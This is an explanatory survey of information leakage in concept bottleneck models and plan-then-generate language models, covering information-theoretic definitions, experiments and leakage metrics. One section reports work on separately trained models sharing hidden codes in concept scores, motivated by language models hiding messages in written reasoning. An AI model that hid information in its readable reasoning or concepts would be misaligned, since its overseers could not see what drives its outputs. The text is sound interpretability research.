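# Information leakage through concept and plan bottlenecks in language models

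## Concept layers, plans and the claim to be tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers that usually have no names. A radiologist who wants to know why a network graded a knee as badly arthritic can learn nothing from its thousands of intermediate values. To address this, some networks are built so that the computation has to go through a layer in which every unit has a name people understand, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". In some language models, it has to go through a plan written in plain words before the answer. The designers hope that the named layer or the plan shows the reasons for the output.

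The hope can fail in two ways. A unit can carry information that its name does not cover (leakage), or the network can have a second route from input to output that skips the readable layer (a side channel). Most research on leakage concerns image classifiers, and only a few language models with trained concept layers exist, so it matters which kind of system a finding comes from.

### The concept bottleneck model

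*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the basic design, though face and animal recognition systems from 2009 already worked in a similar way. A concept predictor g takes the input x, such as the pixels of an x-ray, and produces k numbers, one for each concept on a list that people drew up beforehand. An output predictor f takes only those k numbers and produces the prediction ŷ = f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues built such models for knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade as the output, and for photographs of birds, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and 200 species to choose from. Converting an existing network into such a model involves resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty for every unit that departs from the human annotation of its concept. The annotations are needed only for training, since the model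 predicts the concepts itself when in use.

In an invented example, a knee model has just two labelled units. The concept predictor gives 0.9 for "bone spur" and 0.2 for "narrow joint space", and the output predictor computes severity as twice the first plus the second, which makes 2.0. A reader can see that the spur accounts for 1.8 of it. If the radiologist recognises that the spur is really a flaw in the image, she can set 0.9 to 0 by hand, and the severity falls to 0.2. This correction, called an intervention, changes a value inside the model and implies nothing about what causes arthritis. Correcting a unit for swelling could be useful because swelling goes along with arthritis, even if swelling does not cause it. Researchers call a model intervenable to the degree that such corrections move its output the way an expert would expect.

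Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, while f learns to predict the target from the true concept annotations. The two parts first meet when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error on the target plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a weight that the developer picks. As λ shrinks to zero, the result approaches an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the opposite extreme, with λ growing without limit.

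The training regimes differ in how far f and g can adapt to each other. In independent training, f is trained only on the annotators' values. In sequential training, f can learn regularities in g's predictions. In joint training, g can also shift its predictions to suit f, which directly affects how leakage arises.

A separate choice is which values g passes to f. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft concepts, where g's probability for each concept is left as it is, from hard concepts, where a threshold turns it into a yes or no. Independent training does not guarantee hard concepts, because f may learn from zeros and ones and still receive g's continuous scores in use. Some models pass on logits, the unbounded scores from which a network calculates its probabilities. Koh and colleagues did this in their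 sequential and joint bird models, which made interventions awkward because no particular logit stands for "yes". They used the 95th percentile of the unit's values in the training data for a concept that was present and the 5th for one that was absent. Other designs give each concept a whole vector. In the general scheme described in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a scoring function reduces the vector to one probability for the reader, while the output predictor receives the vector itself.

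### The same idea in language models

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and an output head converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A concept layer sits between the hidden state and the output head. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added one for text classification in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset, and trained one unit to follow each concept. They then placed a single linear layer on top, so that each concept's contribution to a class is its activation times a weight. They also set every negative activation to zero, because it was unclear whether a negative value meant that the concept was absent or that its opposite was present.

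Writing text takes more information than a list of concepts can hold, so designs for text generation carry the rest through side channels. Sun and colleagues add an unlabelled layer beside the labelled one in their generating model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its side channel is a residual, the part of the hidden state that remains after subtracting the concept contributions. Koh and colleagues had already considered adding a direct connection from input to output to compensate for an incomplete concept list, but they noted that nobody could then cleanly change one concept, because the extra connection may carry the same concept too.

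The other form puts the readable stage into words. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, survey such systems under the name plan-then-generate. A planner draws a plan from the prompt, and a generator then draws the text:

plan ~ P(plan | prompt), then text ~ P(text | plan, prompt)

Some of these plans are symbolic, such as an ordered list of the facts to mention. Others are latent, meaning vectors that nobody can read, so there is no inspection to test. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) uses a plan in ordinary language. One language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default) writes a plan of up to 100 tokens for a problem without access to the answer. A diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, then generates the solution with that plan as a guide. In the general formula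 above, the prompt appears in the second step as well as the first. A generator built this way receives the whole question and may use the plan a great deal or hardly at all.

### Counting what a reader misses

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the promise of this approach as letting a human supervisor understand a prediction by inspecting the predicted concepts. Testing that promise requires measuring how much the supervisor could still be missing, which can be done with information theory.

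Entropy, written H(A), is the average uncertainty about A, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47, because guessing heads is usually right. The formula is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the possible values of A. The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the average drop in uncertainty about A from learning B, where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty that remains. It is zero exactly when B doesn't help predict A. The conditional version, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A, on average, when C is already known.

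Now let X be the input, Ŷ the model's own output, and M what the reader sees, read at the meaning of its labels. Inspection reveals everything the input contributes to the output only if

I(Ŷ; X | M) = 0.

This means that a reader who knows M would predict the output no better by also seeing the entire input. Randomness in the output that is unrelated to the input does not count against the model.

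When the quantity is above zero, it helps to know where the missing information travelled. Let Z be the full activations of the labelled units, down to the last decimal, and R whatever passes through a side channel. M is a coarser version of Z. Provided that the input fixes both Z and R, and affects the output only through them, the chain rule of mutual information splits the shortfall in two:

I(Ŷ; X | M) = I(Ŷ; Z | M) + I(Ŷ; R | M, Z)

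The first term is leakage and the second is the side channel's share. Neither can be negative, so the claim holds only if both are zero. An invented knee model with a single labelled unit shows the arithmetic. Four kinds of x-ray turn up equally often:

| X-ray | "Bone spur" score (Z) | Reader's version (M) | Side channel (R) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | spur | 0 | severe |
| B | 0.91 | spur | 0 | moderate |
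| C | 0.05 | no spur | 1 | moderate |
| D | 0.05 | no spur | 0 | mild |

The output has 1.5 bits of entropy. A reader who knows only "spur" or "no spur" still faces an even choice between two grades, which leaves one bit, so the label accounts for 0.5 bits. The decimals settle the choice between A and B, which is one bit in half of all cases, or 0.5 bits of leakage. They don't distinguish C from D, where the side channel decides, and that accounts for the last 0.5 bits. The label is always correct about the bone spur, but a reader who sees only the label misses two thirds of the information that determined the grade.

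Espinosa Zarlenga counts both routes as leakage. Separating them is useful because fixing leakage through the labelled units means changing those units, while fixing a side channel means closing or narrowing the path. The split depends on the order of the terms. If the side channel carried only a copy of the information already in the decimals, the first term would include all of it and the second would be zero, even though the side channel was in use. A zero in the second term therefore shows only that the side channel adds no new information, not that the model doesn't use it. Both figures are also specific to the inputs they were measured on and may not hold for inputs unlike those.

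For a written plan, Z is the exact wording, M is the plain meaning, and R is the generator's direct access to the prompt. Leakage would occur, for instance, if the choice between two synonymous phrasings changed the answer. Planners usually pick their words partly at random, so the prompt alone does not determine Z. The equation holds again if an auditor treats the random seed as part of the input. Otherwise, the two terms together are an upper bound on the shortfall.

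### Why exact values do not help

Showing the reader every decimal makes the first term, I(Ŷ; Z | M), zero by definition, because M then includes all of Z. But suppose the table shows 0.93 for one x-ray and 0.91 for another, both beside the words "bone spur". The reader can't tell from those words why the first knee is severe and the second moderate.

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a pair consisting of a variable the model computes with and a description of that variable for people. In their example, a unit labelled "sports" also encodes something about gender. The unit's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly, and the effect of editing it can be predicted exactly, while the description remains incomplete. Leakage is a fault in the description, so more precision about the variable cannot repair it. M must therefore consist of meanings, and can include digits only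 to the extent that the label gives them meaning.

That rule is hard to apply because a soft concept's decimals have an intended meaning. A score of 0.6 should mean that a bone spur is 60 per cent likely. Lockhart and colleagues argue for keeping this uncertainty, because when the data make it impossible to determine a concept, the uncertainty may itself help to predict the target, and a yes or no discards it. Legitimate uncertainty is counted as leakage if M contains only the yes or no, but real leakage is missed if M contains the whole score. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts whatever soft concepts add to the hard ones as leakage. That seems the safer choice for an audit, since a coarser M can overstate the amount hidden from the reader but cannot understate it.

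Interpretability also depends on the reader. *GlanceNets* (2022) treats a learned representation as interpretable only if it has the same, or nearly the same, meaning for the model's user. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) develops this idea by defining interpretability as alignment between the machine's representation and the person's, and ties leakage to that alignment. So an auditor should write down what each label means, and to whom, before measuring anything. Otherwise the auditor can too easily broaden a label's meaning afterwards to fit whatever information the unit turned out to carry.

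Even when leakage is truly zero, the concept labels can be wrong. A unit labelled "bone spur" could respond to a hospital's stamp on the X-ray instead and output only yes or no. The equation would give zero because the output carries nothing beyond that yes or no, but readers would be misled about what the unit detects. Koh and colleagues check for this kind of mismatch by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, but they caution that a model can score well on a skewed test set by relying on a spurious correlation.

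*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) sets a stricter standard that would detect the stamp. It requires I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0 for each unit j, where C_j is the true value of the unit's concept. This means that once C_j is known, the input gives no further information about the unit's activation. The unit must be sufficient, encoding all of its concept, and minimal, encoding only its concept. Ordinary training requires only sufficiency, which a unit could satisfy even if it encoded the entire input. The condition doesn't consider the output, so it counts extra information as a violation even if the output predictor never uses it. It also counts a misread x-ray as a violation, even though the reader can see the wrong "yes" on the screen. The standard is a sound target for a designer, but it is stricter than the inspection claim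 requires.

### Concept completeness is a different property

A concept list is complete if the true concepts contain all the information the input has about the true target. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where X is the input, Y is the correct answer (for example, the radiologist's grade) and C is the true concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that concept bottleneck models implicitly assume completeness. The formula describes only the task and the concept list, whereas the inspection claim is about what drives a particular model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

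Incompleteness and leakage can each occur without the other. Suppose a classifier has to recognise reptiles and its concept list lacks "scales". With hard concepts and no side channel, it will make mistakes that training cannot remove, because the list is badly incomplete. But the displayed yes-or-no values still determine every answer, so I(Ŷ; X | M) is zero.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), the information the predicted concepts ĉ give about the true target y beyond the true concepts c. If the concept list is complete, this is zero for any model, because ĉ is computed from the input, and the input adds nothing about y once c is known. The output predictor may still respond to the difference between predicted concept values of 0.91 and 0.93. This doesn't improve its accuracy, but it changes its answers for a reason the reader cannot see. A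 leakage score based on the true targets can miss this entirely, so a test of the inspection claim has to use the model's own outputs.

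## How labelled units come to carry unlabelled information

### A second message in the decimals

Koh and colleagues correctly describe the architecture of a concept bottleneck model when they write that the output relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". However, the architecture limits only how many numbers reach the output predictor. A single number with enough decimal places can hold a lot of information, and training determines what information those decimal places hold.

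Joint training minimises a concept loss and an output loss. The concept loss falls as each unit's score gets closer to the annotators' yes-or-no label. The output loss falls when the output predictor receives any information that helps it predict the target. Neither loss penalises extra information, so a score can vary slightly between inputs while staying on the correct side of the boundary between yes and no, and the output predictor can learn to use this variation.

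*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* illustrates this with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so neither concept distinguishes them. The concept predictor can still learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, and the output predictor can compare the two scores. A single unit can also be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fur" scores 0.91 for every cat and 0.94 for every dog. The reader correctly sees "fur: present" both times, but an output predictor with a threshold of 0.925 classifies every animal correctly. If cats and dogs are equally common, the class has one bit of entropy. Since the label is "present" for every animal, the score supplies that whole bit, and the leakage term I(Ŷ; Z | M) is one bit.

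This second message barely raises the concept loss, which is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The loss is 0.0943 for a cat and 0.0619 for a dog, or 0.0781 on average. Giving every animal 0.925 would make it 0.0780, a difference of about 0.00013 before rounding. The code can reduce the output loss, calculated the same way, from 0.693 (a coin toss) to nearly zero. Since the joint objective multiplies the concept loss by λ, λ would have to be above 5,000 for the code to increase the total loss. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used λ = 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds, the same values as Koh and colleagues.

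More confident scores can leak information too. Scores of 0.989 and 0.991 carry the same bit and add even less to the concept loss, although the output predictor has to be more sensitive to detect it. Models that pass on logits make the bit easier to detect, because logits stretch out differences near 0 and 1. For example, 0.91 and 0.94 become 2.31 and 2.75. The units can also carry more than one bit together. Naming one of 200 bird species takes about 7.6 bits, and just eight of the bird model's 112 units, each moving between two levels, have 256 combinations.

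### One unit that did the work of ten

Margeloiu and colleagues published the first direct test in May 2021. They reasoned that a model with a single labelled unit should predict about as well as someone who knows only the true value of that concept. They trained ten one-unit models on the knee x-rays under each training regime, one for each clinical concept, and compared them with a "concept oracle", which predicts severity from the true concept value. The table gives the typical error in the severity grade (root mean square error, lower is better).

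| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

In the joint models, a single unit carried nearly all the information that the ten-unit model used to grade a knee, whichever concept it was labelled with. This is an easy case for leakage because severity is itself one number, so the unit only has to move towards the severity grade while still tracking its concept.

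Margeloiu and colleagues judged that the sequential and independent models performed much like the oracle, and suggested that independent training might be the only way to achieve what the design is meant to achieve. Their figures look a little less reassuring, because the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth. A predicted concept that is more useful than the true one must contain information that the true one lacks. Some of this information may be legitimate, since the knee concepts are graded and a score between two grades can describe a knee better than the annotator's whole number. The independent models, whose output predictors never saw a predicted score in training, also beat the oracle on six concepts.

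In the second part of the study, Margeloiu and colleagues examined where in the picture each unit gets its evidence. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit's score, for bird photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg, in either the joint or the independent model. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same kind of maps, including one for a bill length unit whose prediction did not require the bill to be visible.

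These maps are weaker evidence of leakage than the error figures. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods may suit concept layers poorly. The bird dataset also makes the behaviour more likely, because in the usual version every bird of a species has the same annotations, so a network that recognises the species can infer the leg colour without detecting the leg. Such a unit has learned its concept in an unexpected way, but it does not necessarily pass on anything beyond yes or no. The maps do show that high concept accuracy does not prove that a unit responds to the thing it is named after.

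The researchers also applied saliency methods to the output predictor to see which concepts mattered for each species. If the model used concepts as intended, its pattern of importance should resemble the oracle's. The share of variation the two patterns had in common (R²) was 0.47 for the sequential bird model and 0.24 for the joint one.

### Leakage that nobody trained for

A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept predictors leak information about the target even when they are trained without seeing it. Until then it was reasonable to attribute leakage to joint training, because training a concept predictor without the target does not reward it for encoding information about the target.

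In one experiment, researchers removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a concept predictor on only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", then fixed it and trained an output predictor to tell odd from even using only the two concept scores. Because both concepts are false for every remaining image, the true labels would allow only chance accuracy, 50 per cent, but the model reached 69 per cent. Lockhart and colleagues later ran a version without threes and fours and got 67 per cent with soft concepts and 51 per cent with hard ones.

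A concept predictor draws a boundary between "yes" and "no", and its score depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Two images that are both clearly "not a four" can therefore get different scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "four" and "five" scores correlated strongly (−0.72 and −0.67) with an image's position along the direction in which the images differ most. That position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. The scores roughly indicated where each image lay along this direction, and the output predictor learned to use that information.

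Lockhart and colleagues built a simpler case that can be worked through by hand. Their points form four clusters at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is false for the lower two clusters and true for the upper two, while the target is 0, 1, 0 and 1 from lowest to highest, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the target. A concept predictor that learns the height and converts it into a probability with the standard S-shaped function gives the clusters scores of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Rounding these scores to yes or no gives the correct concept label for every cluster but removes the information about the target, because only the unrounded scores separate all four clusters. In the experiment, which had some scatter around each centre, the unrounded scores gave 86 per cent accuracy on the target and the rounded ones 50 per cent.

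How much unlabelled information gets through depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' toy datasets, the true concepts predicted the target with 74.5 per cent accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9 per cent when its units passed on unbounded scores, and 89.5 per cent when an S-shaped function limited those scores to between 0 and 1. A network with no concepts reached 99.3 per cent. So a developer can't conclude that the concepts explain the task because a concept model is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, since the concept layer may have let most of the input through.

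### Whether hard concepts escape

Rounding soft concept values to 0 or 1 should stop leakage if the extra information is carried only in the decimals. Lockhart and colleagues call leakage solely a symptom of soft concepts, and *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* also treats hard concepts as safe. Mahinpei and colleagues were less sure that hard concepts prevent leakage, because of an experiment they ran with meaningless concepts.

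Mahinpei and colleagues also divided the space of digit images, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7, with random flat boundaries. Each concept was which side of a boundary an image fell on. With one concept, a model told odd from even 56 per cent of the time from hard values and 59 per cent from soft ones. With ten, the figures were 73 and 83 per cent, and with a hundred, 78 and 92. A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99. Even hard values from a hundred meaningless concepts gave far better results than guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that leakage may always be an issue for such models, whatever the form of the concepts. Makonnen and colleagues cite the work as showing that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones.

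Much of the disagreement is about definitions. If a reader also sees the hard values, they contain no hidden information, so the leakage term is zero. The random concepts did divide the images in a way related to parity. The experiment is a good warning against a different inference, that concepts must be relevant because a model built on them is accurate.

Hard concepts can still encode extra information in their errors. For example, a jointly trained model might answer "no fur" for every dog. The reader can see that answer and predict the output from it, but "fur" no longer means fur. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would register this as leakage, because it quantifies what the predicted concepts reveal about the target beyond what the true concepts do. Checking concept accuracy class by class would also expose it, but would not expose a code in the third decimal of a concept's score.

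### Separate training runs, the same code

One researcher used the bird photographs to test whether each network encodes the unlabelled information in its own way, so that a second network could not use the first one's concept outputs. The experiments were exploratory and their results still preliminary. The models started from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, and had newly initialised layers for the concepts and the species.

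The researcher kept the individual labels for each photograph instead of using the usual species-wide annotations. This makes the task harder and leaves a lot of room for leakage to improve accuracy. A sequential model identified the right species about 40 per cent of the time and a joint model about 70 per cent. When the researcher replaced the predicted concepts with the human labels, the joint model did worse than the sequential one, with accuracy of about 15 per cent for joint models, 30 for sequential and 50 for independent. The joint model's output predictor had learned to depend on information that the human labels didn't contain.

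The researcher then trained two joint models separately and fed the concept scores of one into the output predictor of the other. This combination worked almost as well as the original pairing. The two models had learned to encode the same hidden information in much the same way, and at about the same speed. The researcher had meant to make hidden codes useless by randomly swapping the pairings half of the time during training, but this barely changed the loss curves.

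Some changes weakened the match. Adding dropout (switching off random units during training) to one of the models lowered the accuracy of the mixed pair, though it stayed far above that of a sequential model. Training the two models with very different weights on the concept loss lowered accuracy much more. Models trained from random values instead of a pretrained network did not share a code, which suggests that the common code comes from features the pretrained network already had. But these models were also much less accurate, so they may have learned too little to share.

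More surprisingly, the sequential model's output predictor did better with concept scores from joint models than with scores from its own model's concept predictor, although it had not been trained on joint models' scores. So at least some of the extra information was in a form that an output predictor could use even if it had been trained only on scores from a model that was trained just to predict the concepts. The researcher inferred that freezing one half of a model while retraining the other would not reliably remove the hidden information.

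The location of the code was also partly predictable. Units whose concept is nearly always absent or nearly always present moved furthest from the sequential model's scores. Such a unit carries little information about its own concept, which leaves room for other information. The strength of this relationship varied considerably between models, but it can help an auditor choose which units to check first. It also means that two models trained from the same pretrained network do not provide independent evidence. If they agree on a unit's scores, the same information may be hidden there in both.

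The researcher's wider interest was in language models that might hide messages in their written reasoning. Shared codes would be easier to find there but harder to remove by mixing models. The bird experiments are a single data point on this question, and text has different places to hide information.

### Sufficient but not minimal

The cases so far have a common cause, which Almudévar and colleagues trace to the objective itself: it asks for units that are sufficient, but not for minimal ones. An identity shows what that leaves open. Because a unit Z_j gets all its information from the input X, including whatever it knows about its concept C_j,

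I(Z_j; X) = I(Z_j; C_j) + I(Z_j; X | C_j).

The left side is all the information the unit carries about the input. The concept loss pushes up the first term on the right but doesn't constrain the second, which is the information unrelated to the concept. The output loss rewards that information if it helps predict the target. Almudévar and colleagues say there was never a bottleneck, because a bottleneck in information theory is a limit on how much information gets through, and the standard objective contains no such limit.

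They tested the argument on image datasets by leaving known attributes off the concept list and checking whether the concept layer still encoded them. In one dataset, Shapes3D, a model has to name the shape of an object in a computer-drawn scene. The list left out the floor and wall colours and the orientation of the scene, which has no bearing on the shape. With the listed concepts already known, the concept layer of a standard concept bottleneck model reduced the remaining uncertainty about the colours by 18 per cent and about the orientation by 21 per cent. In an ordinary network without concept training, the figures were 46 and 43 per cent. Concept training reduced the unlisted information but did not eliminate it, even for the irrelevant orientation.

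In the same experiment, the standard concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly every time, while a variant that passed on only yes-or-no concepts was correct 30 per cent of the time. Both predicted the listed concepts perfectly, so most of the standard model's success must have come from information outside those concepts, which a check of concept accuracy would not have detected.

The results on photographs were less clear-cut. On the birds, the concept layer removed only 3.8 per cent of the uncertainty about the unlisted attributes, the same as an ordinary network. This figure is low partly because it is a share of the total uncertainty about an attribute, and the listed bird attributes already predict much of the unlisted ones, which leaves little for leakage to add. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the concept layer removed 18.5 per cent, against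 19.8 per cent for the ordinary network. In both cases, concept training hardly reduced the extra information about unlisted attributes.

The layer did discard about half of the surplus on Shapes3D, so "never" is a little strong. But it did so as a side effect, and a developer can't know in advance how large that effect will be. Almudévar and colleagues propose the obvious response, which is to add a penalty for the second term.

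### What makes leakage worse

The evidence is clearest for joint training, where the results depend heavily on λ, the weight on the concept loss. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* varied λ on the bird photographs. With λ at 1, the model got all 112 concepts right for 47.7 per cent of the photographs and named the species correctly for 75.4 per cent. With λ at 0.01, it got all the concepts right for only 0.1 per cent, but the species for 82.1 per cent. A reader of the second model would nearly always see at least one wrong concept beside a usually correct answer. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from a patient's vital signs, the same reduction in λ cut concept accuracy from 38.7 to 32.1 per cent and left the accuracy of the score unchanged at 48 per cent.

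Incomplete concept lists also encourage leakage, because the output predictor then needs information that units encoding only their labelled concepts cannot supply. Mahinpei and colleagues built a test case in which the amount of missing information can be calculated. Three independent quantities are each positive or negative, and the target is whether at least two are positive. The first two signs determine the target when they agree but leave it at even odds when they differ, so a model using only those signs can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. A joint model with units for only those two signs scored above 90 per cent, and each unit carried some information about the third sign. The AUC measures this leakage as the probability that a unit scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance level. For the third sign, it was about 0.75 for both units,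 compared with about 0.65 when the model had a third unit labelled for that sign.

Even with a spare unlabelled unit meant to capture the missing sign, the labelled units still carried information about it, and their AUC for the sign fell only to about 0.69. The spare unit's own AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4, which Mahinpei and colleagues interpret as a failure to align consistently with the sign. Part of that spread could come from runs in which the unit learned the sign in reverse, since an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1.

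Outside toy data, concept sets are also usually incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that annotating many concepts is expensive and that nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. Lists generated by language models don't solve this, as the models built on them still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. In his test on the birds, removing concepts hurt independent models more than those that were free to leak. Incomplete concept sets are not the only cause of leakage, however. Mahinpei and colleagues' three-sign model showed traces of the wrong concepts in every unit even when its list was complete, whereas *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes leakage entirely to insufficient concept sets.

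Adding concepts to the list can either reduce or increase leakage. In simulations with artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues estimated more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200, though they note that leakage may also be harder to estimate accurately in the smaller setting. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with random concepts, the advantage of soft over hard values grew from 3 percentage points with one concept to 14 with a hundred. These findings are compatible because a relevant concept leaves less unlabelled information to leak, while any additional soft unit, relevant or not, adds capacity to carry it.

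Correlations between concepts also allow leakage. Standard models predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent that fur and scales exclude each other. If a blurred photograph could show either a furry mammal or a scaly reptile, both concepts get 0.5, and converting each score separately to a yes or no can give an animal with both or neither. An output predictor that receives the soft scores can learn that this pair of values means "one or the other". *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* found its gap between soft and hard models on two datasets with complete concept lists, and attributes the gap to this inability to represent dependencies between concepts. Correlation can also lead a unit to use the wrong evidence. If red legs always appear with black wings in the training photographs, a unit for leg colour can rely on the wings without any loss of training accuracy.

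A concept layer can still leak information after its correlations are removed. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which makes the internal dimensions uncorrelated, on a digit task with the concepts "is a one", "is a two" and "is a three". They could still predict any of the three concepts from any dimension they examined. Uncorrelated variables can still share a good deal of mutual information, and each concept's full representation contained more information than the single summary value used in the purity checks.

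The flexibility of the output predictor matters most when the concept predictor isn't trained jointly with it. In Lockhart and colleagues' four clusters, the target alternates along the concept score, so the output predictor has to learn several cutoffs to separate the classes. A linear layer on that one score would miss most of the leaked information. Under joint training, the concept predictor can rearrange its scores until a simple rule is enough. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the jointly trained soft bird models leaked even though their output predictors were linear.

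A linear output predictor can also use unlabelled information if there are enough units. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers image embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a pretrained network converts pictures. Suppose flat boundaries can separate the classes in an embedding with d numbers, and a concept layer then replaces those numbers with scores for random concepts. The paper proves that flat boundaries can very probably still separate the classes once the number of concepts is in proportion to d, because d independent measurements of a list of d numbers are enough to reconstruct it. Nothing in this argument is specific to pictures. The concepts in Sun and colleagues' text classifier are far from random, but its linear output layer alone is not evidence that the concepts' contributions contain only the information their labels describe.

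## Measuring extra information in labelled units

The least demanding tests for leakage compare accuracies, and the more demanding ones estimate information in bits. An auditor can run nearly all of them on stored concept scores without retraining the model. Most require true concept labels for a set of test inputs. Most also measure information about the correct answer, although the inspection claim is about the model's own output.

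### Surplus accuracy

If a model predicts the target better from its own concept scores than anyone could from the true concepts, the scores must contain something extra. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as this surplus:

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0)

Here ACC_optimal is the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the true concepts. The auditor estimates it by training one extra classifier on the true concept labels and measuring that classifier's accuracy.

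Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on small photographs of clothing, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover, and a classifier given the true concepts was right 60 per cent of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2 per cent from its predicted concepts, a surplus of 31 percentage points. When they added three concepts about seasons, the true concepts determined every class, and accuracy from them rose to 100 per cent. The standard model scored 92 per cent, so its surplus was zero. It may leak less with the fuller list, because extra information would improve its accuracy less, but this test can no longer show whether it does.

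A surplus proves leakage. If the scores contained nothing about the target beyond the true concepts, someone who knew those concepts could imitate the scores by adding suitable random noise, pass the result to the output predictor, and be right as often as the model. The model's accuracy therefore couldn't exceed the best possible with the true concepts. This argument requires a model without a side channel, since a side channel can legitimately add information. It also requires a reference classifier close to the optimum, because a poor one can produce a surplus even without leakage.

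The absence of a surplus does not rule out leakage, because mistakes in the concepts can offset its effect on accuracy. In an invented example, the true concepts allow 90 per cent accuracy. The model misreads some concepts, which would lower its accuracy to 75 per cent, but leaked information raises it to 87 per cent. There is no surplus, although leakage adds 12 points. A real case is Margeloiu and colleagues' joint knee model, which showed a surplus with one unit at a time but not with all ten concepts.

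The result also depends on which labels are treated as true. Kalampalikis and colleagues got a reference of 100 per cent on the bird photographs because the usual labels are the same for every photograph of a species and are enough to identify it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original labels for each photograph. Their best classifier identified only 37.5 per cent of the birds from these labels, while a joint model trained on them reached 58.2 per cent. The same 112 concepts can therefore give a surplus of zero or of about 21 points.

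Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5 per cent as a strict ceiling. A single annotator labelled each photograph, and an image model may detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label can't record. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from the model detecting concepts better than the annotators did.

### Irrelevant concepts and the F1 gap

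An auditor can get around the lack of headroom by using only concepts that should be useless for the task, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with "is a four" and "is a five". This is difficult with real concept lists, which rarely contain concepts that have no bearing on the target. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* treats leakage more generally, as a failure to separate a concept's content from factors irrelevant to it.

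Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turn the test into a score for a whole list:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the target, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the target, one on the true labels and one on the model's predicted values.
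3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives found, and 1 is perfect.)
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, count negative gaps as zero, and average.

The formula is

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0), with Z = 1 − (1/k) Σ F1_true(ℓ)

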